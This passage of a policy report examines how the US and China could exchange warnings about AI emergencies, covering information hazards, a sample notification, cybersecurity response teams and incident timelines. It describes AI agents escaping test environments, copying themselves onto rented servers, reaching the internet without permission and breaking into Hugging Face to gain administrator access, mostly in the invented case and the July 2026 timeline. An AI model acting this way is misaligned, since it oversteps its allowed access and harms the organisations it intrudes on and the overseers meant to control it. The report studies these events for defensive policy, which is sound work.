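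How much the recipient should believe depends on what a liar would also be willing to send. Take some invented figures. Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that an intrusion was deliberate. Washington would call every real accident an accident, but it would also use the same excuse for 75% of deliberate attacks. By Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance of a deliberate attack after such a message is

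(0.4 × 0.75) / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1) = 33%

So a bare denial hardly helps. Now suppose the message includes technical details that Chinese investigators can check against their own records, and that Washington would supply them in 60% of real accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, because they would expose an operation. The chance falls to

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 10%

Checkable facts are therefore the best protection against deception, which supports Karson and Koh's decision to limit the channel to technical information. But these facts cannot prove intent, and an attacker who expected the recipient to rely on them might reveal some true details to make a lie convincing. The recipient should check a warning before taking any step that would be dangerous if the warning were false.

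### Would China demand something in return?

This is the most serious of the three objections, because what it warns of has happened before. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Chinese delegation in Geneva was motivated to get American export controls lifted. He urges Washington to reject any deal that trades advanced chips for safety promises. Chris McGuire, who favours tighter controls, likewise wants them kept out of the safety talks, though he also hopes the talks will produce some constraints on China's development of AI. To Beijing, that would look like the same tactic, with the United States using safety talks to limit China's AI development.

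Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to fear the same events about equally, since neither can then demand concessions from the other in return for a channel it needs itself. They see signs of this in Xi's repeated calls for risk warning and emergency response, and in the alarm that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, caused in both capitals. Singer adds that a Shanghai laboratory has tested models for extreme risks and found results similar to Anthropic's. In May, Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising. This evidence shows shared concern, but not that the concern is equal or that it would survive a dispute over something Beijing values more.

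On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Beijing called the move "economic coercion", as WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports, but the presidents still met, and so did the two militaries in Shanghai. China therefore did not make every form of contact conditional on chips, but the AI channel was still untested, so China did not yet have much to withhold there.

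He Lifeng and Bessent both negotiate tariffs and lead the AI dialogue, which makes it needlessly easy for either to trade one for the other or suspend both together. Beijing could still cut off the channel if it moved to permanent contact points at the State Department and the Cyberspace Administration of China, but would have to do so openly and as a separate decision. Washington would also find it easier to refuse to make concessions for the channel if it asked only for the exchange of warnings.

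## What a warning can say without giving secrets away

A government that receives a warning about an AI system wants facts it can check and use, such as where the system is running, how to spot it and how to stop it. Some of those facts could also show a rival what the model can do, how its developer built it, where the sender's defences are weak, or how to repeat the harm. In most emergencies, the useful facts are about the traces a system leaves on other people's computers, so a sender can share them without revealing much about the model. It is harder to warn about a stolen model without revealing secrets, because the most useful fact is what the model can do.

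### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. His paper is a catalogue, and he does not weigh the harms against the benefits of openness. It can therefore help an official spot a danger in a draft warning, but not decide whether to send it. Six of his types apply to AI warnings:

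- Data hazard: specific data are dangerous in themselves. Bostrom's example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An AI equivalent is the code an agent used to break into a network.
- Idea hazard: a general idea is enough, because a capable reader can work out the details. Simply knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible helps anyone trying to build one.
- Attention hazard: the information is already public, but a warning makes it stand out. An attacker has countless options, and a warning about hospital software narrows the search.
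- Enemy hazard: the information makes an adversary stronger.
- Competitiveness hazard: the information helps a competitor, who need not intend any harm.
- Signalling hazard: sending the message reveals something about the sender. Bostrom's examples concern people's reputations, but a warning sent two hours after an escape also shows that the sender can detect one within two hours.

Bostrom adds that clumsy concealment often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable. If a warning leaves "method of escape" blank, the recipient knows what to look for. A standard form should therefore omit the same subjects every time, so that an omission reveals nothing about a particular incident.

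### Who gains from each fact

An incident's facts can be divided into five layers, each useful to different people.

| Layer | Who can use it for protection | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| That something happened | Any state, by watching its networks more closely | That the sender had an accident, and how soon it noticed |
| Signs by which to recognise the system | Anyone running a network the system might reach | Little about the model, but sometimes how the sender tracks it |
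| Protective steps | The same network operators | Which software has an unrepaired flaw |
| Cause | Other developers, and a government that suspects an attack | How to repeat the accident |
| Model details | The developer and any experts helping it | Abilities and methods that a rival could copy |

The signs of an AI emergency are often less secret than they seem. If an AI agent has broken into a Chinese company, the network addresses it used are probably already in the company's logs, so withholding them from Beijing protects very little. Sharing them also lets Beijing check the warning.

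Protective steps need more care, because anyone who reads advice to disconnect a particular remote-access program learns that it has a security flaw. The sender can immediately recommend disconnecting the program, then explain the flaw once the program's maker has fixed it. Similarly, the sender can say that the incident was an accident during a test, which may help prevent retaliation, without explaining how the agent got out.

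Different recipients need different layers of a warning. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop on estimating AI risks whose participants favoured sharing broad insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. In an AI emergency, that could mean sending the first three layers to every state at risk and a fuller account of the cause to the government most likely to suspect an attack. Model details would stay with the developer and its own government's experts.

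Removing names is less useful in an emergency than in research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends anonymising and combining incident data so that companies can share them without exposing their models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests replacing free text with categories so broad that each contains many reports. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so "a Californian developer testing a hacking agent" almost identifies the company. Categories broad enough to hide the company may not give recipients enough detail to act on.

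### How companies share dangerous information

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has run an information-sharing arrangement since March 2025. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They voluntarily share information about flaws in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge useful for biological weapons. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing their own models. The arrangement also has legal safeguards for intellectual property and compliance with competition law.

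Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, or ways of getting round a model's safeguards, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum plans to give some tools only to selected recipients because publishing them would create information hazards. It calls the first year's results promising, but the document gives no figures.

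The Forum separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuous exchange that helps companies prepare for future risks. Incident reporting is a one-way message to an authority after a defined event. Incident response is containing the event and recovering from it. International notification resembles reporting because an event triggers it, but it has to lead to a response by the recipient. Karson and Koh use the Forum's distinctions in their proposal for a US–China channel but prefer the word "notification" because "reporting" sounds like regulation.

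The Forum advises governments against requiring companies to report just because they take part in sharing, since companies would then share less. It also warns against deadlines that a company could meet only if it had already found the root cause. The Forum's members would have to obey any reporting law, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. But the warning about deadlines is still sound, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its first explanation of its own incidents.

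The arrangement shows that competitors can exchange sensitive material if they agree on how it may be used. A court may enforce such an agreement between companies, but no court could enforce one against the Chinese or US government. A government writing to a rival should therefore assume that the rival will use everything in the message for any purpose it likes.

### Warning of a capability before it causes harm

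O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal for IAPS that draws on 66 expert interviews, adapt the way security researchers privately disclose software flaws. Their scheme would warn the US government about a dangerous capability, ideally before the developer releases the model. It has five steps, shown here with one of their examples:

1. A finder discovers the capability. The finder might be the developer, a hired tester, an outside researcher or a government laboratory. In the example, a developer finds partway through training that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
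2. The finder reports to a coordinator, ideally a government office. The report identifies the developer and the model, and gives the test results, the planned precautions and the computing power used. It leaves out the model's architecture, its training data and the training techniques, because thieves could use them to build a competing system.
3. The coordinator sorts the report and sends it to defenders with the right expertise. Here it goes to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.
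4. The defenders verify the report and act on it. CISA confirms the test result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security.
5. Agencies and the developer use the model to find weaknesses in infrastructure so that operators can repair them. A year later, an adversary with a similar model attacks and achieves almost nothing.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

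The scheme gives defenders time only while attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. In the example, the United States benefits because its adversary learns nothing, but notifying Beijing would mean telling the adversary something. American officials could not simply forward the coordinator's report, because it includes the number, type and location of the developer's chips. O'Brien and colleagues leave sharing across borders for further research.

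Officials may not have such a report to edit. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. CAISI's staff would be obvious candidates to decide, within hours, which details are safe to send, but Lee and Hedlin add that CAISI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

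### A sample notification

In this invented case, an American company is testing an agent built to manage computer networks. The agent leaves its test environment, copies itself to rented servers in three countries and begins breaking into the scheduling systems of container ports. The company has stopped the copies on its own machines, but others are still running. One of the ports is Ningbo, so Washington notifies Beijing.

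| Field | What the message contains | What it leaves out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference | Notification 7, first version, sent 3 March at 14:20 GMT; recipients may pass it to affected operators | Nothing |
| 2. Sender | The duty officer at the State Department, with a call-back number exchanged in advance | Names of company staff, whom a rival could target |
| 3. Event | An AI agent under test at an American company is operating outside the company's control | The company's name, to avoid sanctions on it before the facts are clear |
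| 4. Status | Continuing; the company has stopped the copies on its own machines, and the number elsewhere is unknown | How it stopped them, because that would describe its internal controls |
| 5. Time | Active outside the test since about 06:00 GMT on 2 March | When and how the company noticed, because that shows how good its monitoring is |
| 6. Likely targets | Scheduling systems at container ports, including Ningbo | Ports in other countries, whose governments receive their own warnings |
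| 7. Signs | Fourteen network addresses, two file fingerprints (codes that identify a file) and the names of accounts the agent creates; the list may be incomplete | The agent's full logs, which show its methods step by step |
| 8. Protective steps | Check the addresses and block them; disconnect remote access; change passwords; keep copies of affected disks | The software flaw the agent used, until the maker has repaired it |
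| 9. Probable cause | An error in setting up the test, with moderate confidence; no US government body directed the agent | The model's name, design, training and test scores, which a rival could use to assess or copy it |
| 10. Request and next update | Please confirm receipt; the next message will come by 20:20 GMT | Any question about what Chinese monitoring has detected, because it could look like spying |

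Field 5 shows why a government needs to rewrite a company's report before sending it abroad. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the European Commission distinguishes between an incident's start, end and detection. A domestic regulator needs the detection date to judge whether the company reported on time, but a rival could compare it with the start date to work out how long an intruder can go unnoticed.

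For field 9, the Commission asks for the likely cause first and the definitive cause in the final report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that open-ended questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative answers. Two governments could agree on a short list of causes, such as test error, misuse, theft and unknown, with a level of confidence for each. This would also make translation easier.

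The company's name is the detail hardest to justify leaving out. Chinese officials may guess it, and refusing to give it will look evasive if journalists publish it first. The sender could leave it out of the first message to save time, but should probably include it in the second.

### Trusting the message

The recipient first has to know that the message is genuine. A criminal who could imitate the channel might persuade a port to shut down. Calling back on a number agreed in advance is a simple check, and a digital signature is a stronger one. The sender signs with a secret key, and the recipient verifies the signature with a matching key received beforehand. This proves who sent the warning, but not that the warning is true. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for electronic signatures in moving reports from known experts to the front of the queue.

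Bostrom's catalogue does not cover deliberate false alarms because he limits it to true information. Specific signs help guard against such alarms because officials in Ningbo could search their records for the fourteen addresses before closing anything. But a false warning could list the address of a payment service the port depends on, so that blocking it would disrupt the port. Recipients should check what an address is used for before blocking it, and should never run software that arrives with a warning.

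Every true warning reveals something about the sender's monitoring. If an agent has entered five Chinese networks and the American message lists two, Beijing learns that Washington may have missed three. Stating in every message that the list may be incomplete makes that inference less certain but doesn't fully hide the gap. A reply with a full account of what the recipient found would reveal the recipient's monitoring in the same way, so the sample message asks only for confirmation of receipt.

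### Legal limits on what can go to China

MacCarthy and Schonander report that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. American export rules can cover technical information as well as products, so a company's lawyers might want permission before describing how a restricted model escaped, even though a warning gives nobody access to the model.

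Secrecy laws might also make a company hesitate to tell even its own government that a model has worked out classified information about nuclear weapons. O'Brien and colleagues note that the person who prompted the model could face criminal penalties, although the use of AI raises untested legal questions. Officials could reduce both problems by approving the standard fields in advance and requiring legal review only for additions.

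Political suspicion will make officials cautious about sharing information even where the law allows it. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by collecting their output. China called the accusation groundless. An American official who sent Beijing details of a model soon afterwards could expect hard questions from Congress.

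### How little is too little

A sender has good reasons to say little at first. A short message needs fewer approvals and contains fewer early mistakes. Governments are also more likely to send warnings if each one reveals less. A few plain warnings may do more good than a detailed form that governments are too afraid to fill in.

A vague warning can be nearly useless. The Soviet statement on Chernobyl admitted the accident but gave people downwind nothing to act on. The Frontier Model Forum is also concerned about messages that lack context or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions, because they burden the people who have to read them.

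*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes notifying legislatures about offensive military AI in even less detail. The government would only have to confirm that it had carried out an internal review and give its conclusion on proportionality, without the evidence. This may be enough for a legislature whose committees can question officials in closed session, but Beijing cannot question American officials that way, so it needs something it can check for itself.

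When an AI agent is loose on foreign networks, a warning should reasonably include at least one sign of the agent that recipients can look for and one step they can take to protect themselves. If the sender has neither, it should still send the warning and say when it expects to know more. The case for secrecy is much stronger for details of the model, which recipients such as port operators in Ningbo do not need.

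Stolen weights do not fit this rule, because a thief may run the model for weeks without leaving any sign on another country's networks. Other governments can prepare only if they know what the model might do. A sender could describe a defence instead, such as repairing remote-access software within days, but a skilled reader would guess the ability from the advice. The warning could also reach the thief. If the recipient's own intelligence service took the weights, it would learn from the warning that the theft had been discovered and that the model was worth stealing. The sender may not know who the thief is when it has to decide whom to warn, so it might reasonably warn its allies first and its rival only when it sees signs that someone is using the model.

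## Cybersecurity emergency teams as a model

Computer emergency response teams already exchange network addresses to block, file fingerprints and advice on what to disconnect, which made up most of the sample warning about Ningbo. Most of the AI incidents disclosed in 2026 were also computer break-ins, so these teams are obvious candidates to handle the next one. They are good at sending technical warnings to many people quickly, but they have no access to the developer's records, which show what an AI system did and why.

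### From the Morris worm to a global forum

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It hit about 6,000 machines (Claims Journal, 2015) when the internet had roughly 60,000 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory). FIRST, the global association of cybersecurity emergency teams, says in its own history that people responded in isolation, duplicated each other's work and produced conflicting fixes. According to Communications of the ACM, two officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, soon proposed a team that would be on duty around the clock. Twelve days after the worm's release, DARPA agreed with Carnegie Mellon University to set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT.

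A cybersecurity emergency team takes reports of an attack, confirms what is happening, works out who else is at risk and tells them how to protect themselves. It usually owns none of the affected computers and can seldom order anyone to act, so it depends on giving accurate advice and knowing whom to contact.

Other organisations soon set up teams, which struggled to work together across languages and time zones. After a second worm in October 1989, they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1990. According to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026), it now has more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries, including teams from government agencies and companies such as Google and Samsung. FIRST gives its members shared tools for sending alerts, as CERT-FR's *The FIRST* explains, and regular chances to meet, but it doesn't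 command them.

### How an alert travels

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something a system's owner has not allowed. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds one tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. The delay protects users, and a deadline stops the maker from ignoring the problem. The original CERT usually waits no more than 45 days before publishing, whether or not a fix is ready.

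In an invented case, a researcher in Helsinki finds a flaw in a remote-access program that a German company sells to ports across Europe.

1. She writes to the company, gets no answer and turns to Finland's national team.
2. The team reproduces the flaw, reaches the company's engineers through its German counterpart and agrees a publication date with them.
3. At noon on a Monday, before the repair is ready, the company learns that attackers are using the flaw. EU law now gives it until noon on Tuesday to send an early warning to the German team, and until noon on Thursday to send a fuller one.
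4. The German team forwards the warning to national teams wherever the company sells the program.
5. Those teams tell port operators what to look for and what to disconnect.
6. The company releases the repair and publishes the flaw under a CVE number, a standard identifier that lets everyone know they are discussing the same flaw. Its final report is due within 14 days of the repair.

At each step, the sender must specify how widely the information may be shared. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* provides four labels for this, one with a stricter variant. The last column lists possible uses in an AI emergency.

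| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use in an AI warning |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The developer's name, before it is public |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | How the agent escaped |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | Network addresses the agent is using |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not the public | A general account of the agent's methods |
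| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Protective steps |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than the label allows must ask the source first. The labels are not legally binding, according to the American agency CISA. Teams respect them largely because a team that leaks will stop receiving warnings. That threat would not deter an intelligence service that had other ways of learning the same facts. A label can also be too strict. If Washington marked its whole warning TLP:RED, the duty officer in Beijing could not pass it to the port without first asking permission.

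### Deadlines and crisis bodies in the European Union

The deadlines in the German company's case come from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Makers of connected hardware and software must now report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents affecting a product's security. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Before these duties began, companies shared such information mostly through voluntary arrangements, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

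The maker files once, and the receiving national team passes the report on. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally gets a copy at the same time. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page explains that the team may delay forwarding a report in exceptional cases, on justified cybersecurity grounds. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that staff have to type each report into a web form and may have to submit it again if they choose the wrong country's team. Voluntary reports of near misses will come in a later phase.

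The law is not well suited to accidents caused by AI agents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes exploited flaws as those a "malicious actor" is using. An agent that breaks into a company to improve its test score may not count as a malicious actor, though the flaw is just as dangerous to other customers. Regulators could reasonably interpret the phrase broadly, but the duty to report would still fall on the maker of the flawed software, not the agent's developer.

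A separate EU law, the NIS2 directive, covers organisations that run important services, such as hospitals, power companies and cloud providers. It has the same 24-hour and 72-hour steps, with a final report within a month. Where applicable, the organisation must say in its first warning whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. An AI reporting law could ask for the same two pieces of information, because an engineer can give a provisional answer before anyone knows the cause.

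The EU has built two more layers above the technicians. The national teams form the CSIRTs Network, where specialists compare evidence. The European Cyber Crisis Liaison Organisation Network, or EU-CyCLONe, brings together the officials who manage large cyber crises in each government. They use technical findings to assess the consequences and prepare options for ministers, who can coordinate through the EU Council's crisis procedure. This arrangement deals with the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society found in Washington and Beijing. But EU members share laws and a court, and few of them fear an attack from one another.

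### Contact points and cyber hotlines

Governments that are not allies have much less to rely on in a cyber emergency. In May 2024 the United Nations opened a directory in which each participating state can name a diplomatic and a technical contact for serious cyber incidents. More than 100 states have joined, and the UN sends test messages to check that the contacts answer. The directory does not oblige states to give warnings or reply to them. Still, adding an AI contact to each entry would take very little effort, and it would give smaller states a way to reach Washington and Beijing that the planned bilateral channel does not offer them.

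The United States and Russia agreed on three cyber links in June 2013: regular technical exchanges between their emergency teams, use of the nuclear risk reduction centres for urgent cyber messages, and a telephone line between senior security officials. The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration sent a warning through the nuclear centres about Russian interference in the American election. Russia's reply was reportedly noncommittal. Because the message accused Russia of deliberate interference, the exchange is weak evidence of how the link would work in an accident. In April 2022 a Russian security official said that the United States had closed the two countries' cybersecurity channel.

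A 2015 agreement on cybercrime between the United States and China included a hotline for stalled requests. There is no well-documented case of either government using it in an emergency, and the regular talks that supported it lapsed after 2017.

### WannaCry

Technicians dealt with one of the fastest cyber emergencies on record without a treaty or hotline. WannaCry, a program that locked the files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom, began spreading on the morning of Friday 12 May 2017. It moved between machines without anyone clicking on anything, and reached roughly 150 countries over the weekend. In England it disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services.

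The program relied on a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had built and then lost. When the agency learned of the loss, it reportedly warned Microsoft privately, since only Microsoft could build a defence. Microsoft released a patch in March, without mentioning the theft, a month before an anonymous group published the tool. The patch protected everyone who installed it in time, but many organisations had not done so by May. This is a useful precedent for the theft of a dangerous AI model, although a stolen model would be harder to defend against because it might find flaws in many companies' software, and no single company could repair them all.

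On the Friday afternoon, Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, got a copy of the program from another researcher. He saw that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, which he registered for about $11 to count the infected machines. The program shut itself down whenever that address answered, so Hutchins had stopped most of the spread about seven hours after it began, though he did not realize this at first.

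Emergency teams then had to tell administrators not to block the address that WannaCry contacted. Careful administrators normally block any address that a malicious program contacts, but blocking this one would have let WannaCry continue inside the network. The EU's national teams used their joint procedures for the first time in a real incident, and Microsoft issued a patch for versions of Windows it no longer supported.

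Governments took much longer to say who was responsible. The United States publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017, seven months after the attack, with support from Britain and other allies. American prosecutors announced charges against a North Korean programmer in September 2018. The technicians did not need to know the culprit to stop the program, but if a government had wanted to retaliate that weekend, they could not have told it whom to blame or whether the release was deliberate. They were also lucky, since a version without the shutdown feature would have kept spreading until people repaired their machines.

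### Where the model fits AI and where it fails

An existing cybersecurity emergency team could have helped with the Medicare portal breach, in which OpenAI's emailed warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Australia's national cyber centre, a member of FIRST, takes calls around the clock. A call to its duty officer would probably have avoided most of that delay, and the officer would have known which logs the portal's operators should preserve.

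Even when a team knows the facts, however, it may not be able to fix the problem with a patch. A software flaw affects particular versions of a program, and customers can install a fix. But an AI agent that ignores its limits may do so because of how its developer trained it, and closing the flaw it used will not stop it from finding another. Containing such an agent is mainly up to its developer and the companies whose machines it runs on.

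Cybersecurity emergency teams cannot see an AI developer's logs. In July, a national team could have asked its counterparts about the address from which the intruder reached Hugging Face, and might have traced it to the unconnected third party. But it had no right to search OpenAI's records of the test. The law could give teams that right, though companies might then report fewer incidents voluntarily.

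The teams' ordinary work is also growing. In June FIRST forecast that about 66,000 software vulnerabilities would be published in 2026, partly because AI tools now help people find them. The count was running 46% above its February forecast. FIRST says the risk from flaws that attackers can easily exploit has stayed flat, so the immediate strain is on the people who sort the reports.

Politics has already divided the network. FIRST suspended the team from the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022. A network that suspends teams when relations break down will be missing some of them in the emergencies where a misunderstanding is most dangerous.

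China has also restricted what its researchers may share. Under rules in force since September 2021, companies must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. Nobody may share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory that found a dangerous flaw in an American model could therefore tell the model's developer, but probably not CISA or the team at Carnegie Mellon. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company privately told the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used piece of software, about a severe flaw. The ministry enforced the policy by suspending a partnership with the company for failing to tell it promptly.

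Western officials fear that Chinese intelligence agencies use the reported flaws before anyone repairs them. The EU's new law also informs governments of unrepaired flaws, but only those that attackers are already using. Anything sent to a national team may therefore reach that country's intelligence agencies, which is another reason to leave an unrepaired flaw out of a first warning about an AI system.

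### Response teams for AI

Carnegie Mellon, home of the first CERT, also runs a response team for AI security incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) calls it the first of its kind. The university set up the team in 2023 to analyse and respond to AI security threats and incidents, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team now reviews reports from FLARE-AI, an open-source system that lets anyone report a flaw in an AI model.

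*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had from seven to 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight coordinated with other organisations in some way, but recipients did not pass reports on by default, so a researcher who found a flaw common to many models had to write to each developer separately. The researchers built FLARE-AI to address these problems. It turns one form into a standard report that the sender can direct to several developers, databases and emergency teams. The Carnegie Mellon team can then check whether other companies' products share the weakness, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

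The system relies mainly on outsiders who can use a model and notice something wrong. It would have been little help before the July intrusion, because the agents were running in a private test and one of the models was unreleased. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has a scheme through which trusted members exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. The scheme is more useful for learning from incidents than for responding to an emergency.

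Gold Eagle, the American government's newest body, also concentrates on software flaws. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026, the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended, as a clearinghouse that uses advanced AI to sort vulnerability reports and speed up repairs, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). Companies take part voluntarily (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Faster repairs leave an escaped agent fewer ways to break into systems, but they don't help anyone identify or stop it.

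In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers propose building on existing efforts. They want AI companies to join a planned American centre where operators of critical infrastructure would share threats to AI security, and to help rewrite the government's instructions for handling incidents. They also recommend regular exercises. CISA held two on AI in 2024, and the first included OpenAI, Microsoft and observers from four allied countries. They suggest that engagement with China start with talks among officials, academics and companies about how to respond to an incident. Such talks could settle practical matters, such as who answers calls at night, without asking either side to reveal a flaw.

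The Frontier Model Forum also advises governments to use existing institutions for incident response, and warns that a duty to report doesn't create the ability to respond. National teams can already receive a warning and pass it on, but they lack a counterpart inside each large developer who is on duty at all hours, can search the logs and has the authority to stop a model.

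## Fast incidents and slow diplomacy

A cybersecurity team can forward a warning within minutes, but the warning may already be days old when the team receives it. The total delay T is a sum:

T = D + E + A + N + V + R

D is detection, the time from the first harm until the developer notices something wrong. E is internal escalation, in which the developer works out what happened and tells someone outside. A is the government's assessment, N is its decision to notify, and V is delivery of the message. R is reading, which ends when a person who can act has understood the message.

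### Two timelines for the same incident

The count starts at 04:38 GMT on Saturday 11 July 2026, when OpenAI says its agents first made a Hugging Face server disclose internal data. The table's middle column shows events until OpenAI notified Hugging Face. The right-hand column shows a hypothetical case in which Hugging Face was abroad and everyone took as long as the rules allow.

| Step | Hours, as it happened | Hours, with every deadline used in full |
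|---|---|---|
| Detection | 199 | 199 (no deadline exists) |
| Internal escalation | 12 to 36 | 384 |
| Government assessment | None needed | 48 |
| Decision to notify | None needed | 24 |
| Delivery | Same day | 48 |
| Reading | Same day | 24 |
| Total | 211 to 235, or 9 to 10 days | 727, or 30 days |

The figure is a range because OpenAI has not published the hour on 20 July when it made the connection. The 384 hours allow one day to make the connection and then the 15 days that California law gives for a report, although state officials decided that the law did not apply. The last four steps have no deadlines for AI, and Axios notes that Congress has not legislated on how long an investigation should take, so the figures for these steps come from other fields. The International Health Regulations give officials 48 hours to assess an event, 24 to notify and 24 to answer a query, and a call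 on the US–China military link requires 48 hours' notice.

In the real case, detection took between 85% and 94% of the time. If every deadline were used in full, internal escalation would take over half. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 24 hours would reduce the total from 30 days to about 16, and detection would again be the longest step.

Once OpenAI knew of the incident, it notified governments much faster than the law required. It briefed the Trump administration before its public statement of 21 July, according to an unnamed source in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). European Union officials quoted by The Financial Express said that OpenAI had told them privately before the incident became public. A stricter deadline would have changed little here, though it might matter with a less willing developer.

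The 199-hour figure also does not reflect an earlier escalation failure. Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Responders found the board again on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp its significance. OpenAI staff had noticed the behaviour weeks before the intrusion, but the information did not reach senior enough people. The alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, the last at about 5 am on a Sunday in California.

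Hugging Face detected the intruder much sooner, though accounts differ on when. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests it detected the attack on 11 July. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests 13 July. On either date, a warning based on Hugging Face's evidence could have gone out about six days before OpenAI's alarm. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains that several security tools raised signals during the attack, but nobody gave them high enough priority or put them together.

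Even a delivered message may go unread. OpenAI says it first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July. The two companies did not compare their evidence until 20 July.

### Minutes or days

The Slammer worm, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software, began spreading on 25 January 2003. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had infected most of the roughly 75,000 machines it reached. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic jammed networks, put bank machines out of service and disrupted an emergency-call centre near Seattle. Installing a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier would have helped, but the worm spread too fast for a phone call after its release to stop the first wave.

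Automated trading produced a similar problem on 6 May 2010, in what is known as the Flash Crash. A large automated sell order hit an already unsettled American market, and from 2.41 pm in New York the main stock-index futures contract fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The exchange's computers then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, which stopped the fall, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for a few minutes, but most had recovered by about 3 pm. Exchanges later repaired part of the damage by cancelling thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

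The speed of AI-run cyberattacks is harder to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. One simulation has 32 steps, from first entry to reaching a protected database, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI reports that a newer version did so in 6 of 10. These results show that a model can do more than two working days of expert labour by itself, but not how quickly, and the simulated networks were small and undefended.

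In the July intrusion, Hugging Face credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first disclosure of data, according to OpenAI. Later that day the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. noze counts 7,677 actions on 11 July, more than five a minute. That is far too fast for a person to follow each action, but the whole intrusion lasted 58 hours.

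A warning can limit the harm only if T is shorter than the time in which the harm happens. Here is how a warning that took 24 hours from start to finish would have fared:

| Event | How long it lasted | A warning after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 10 minutes for most infections | Too late |
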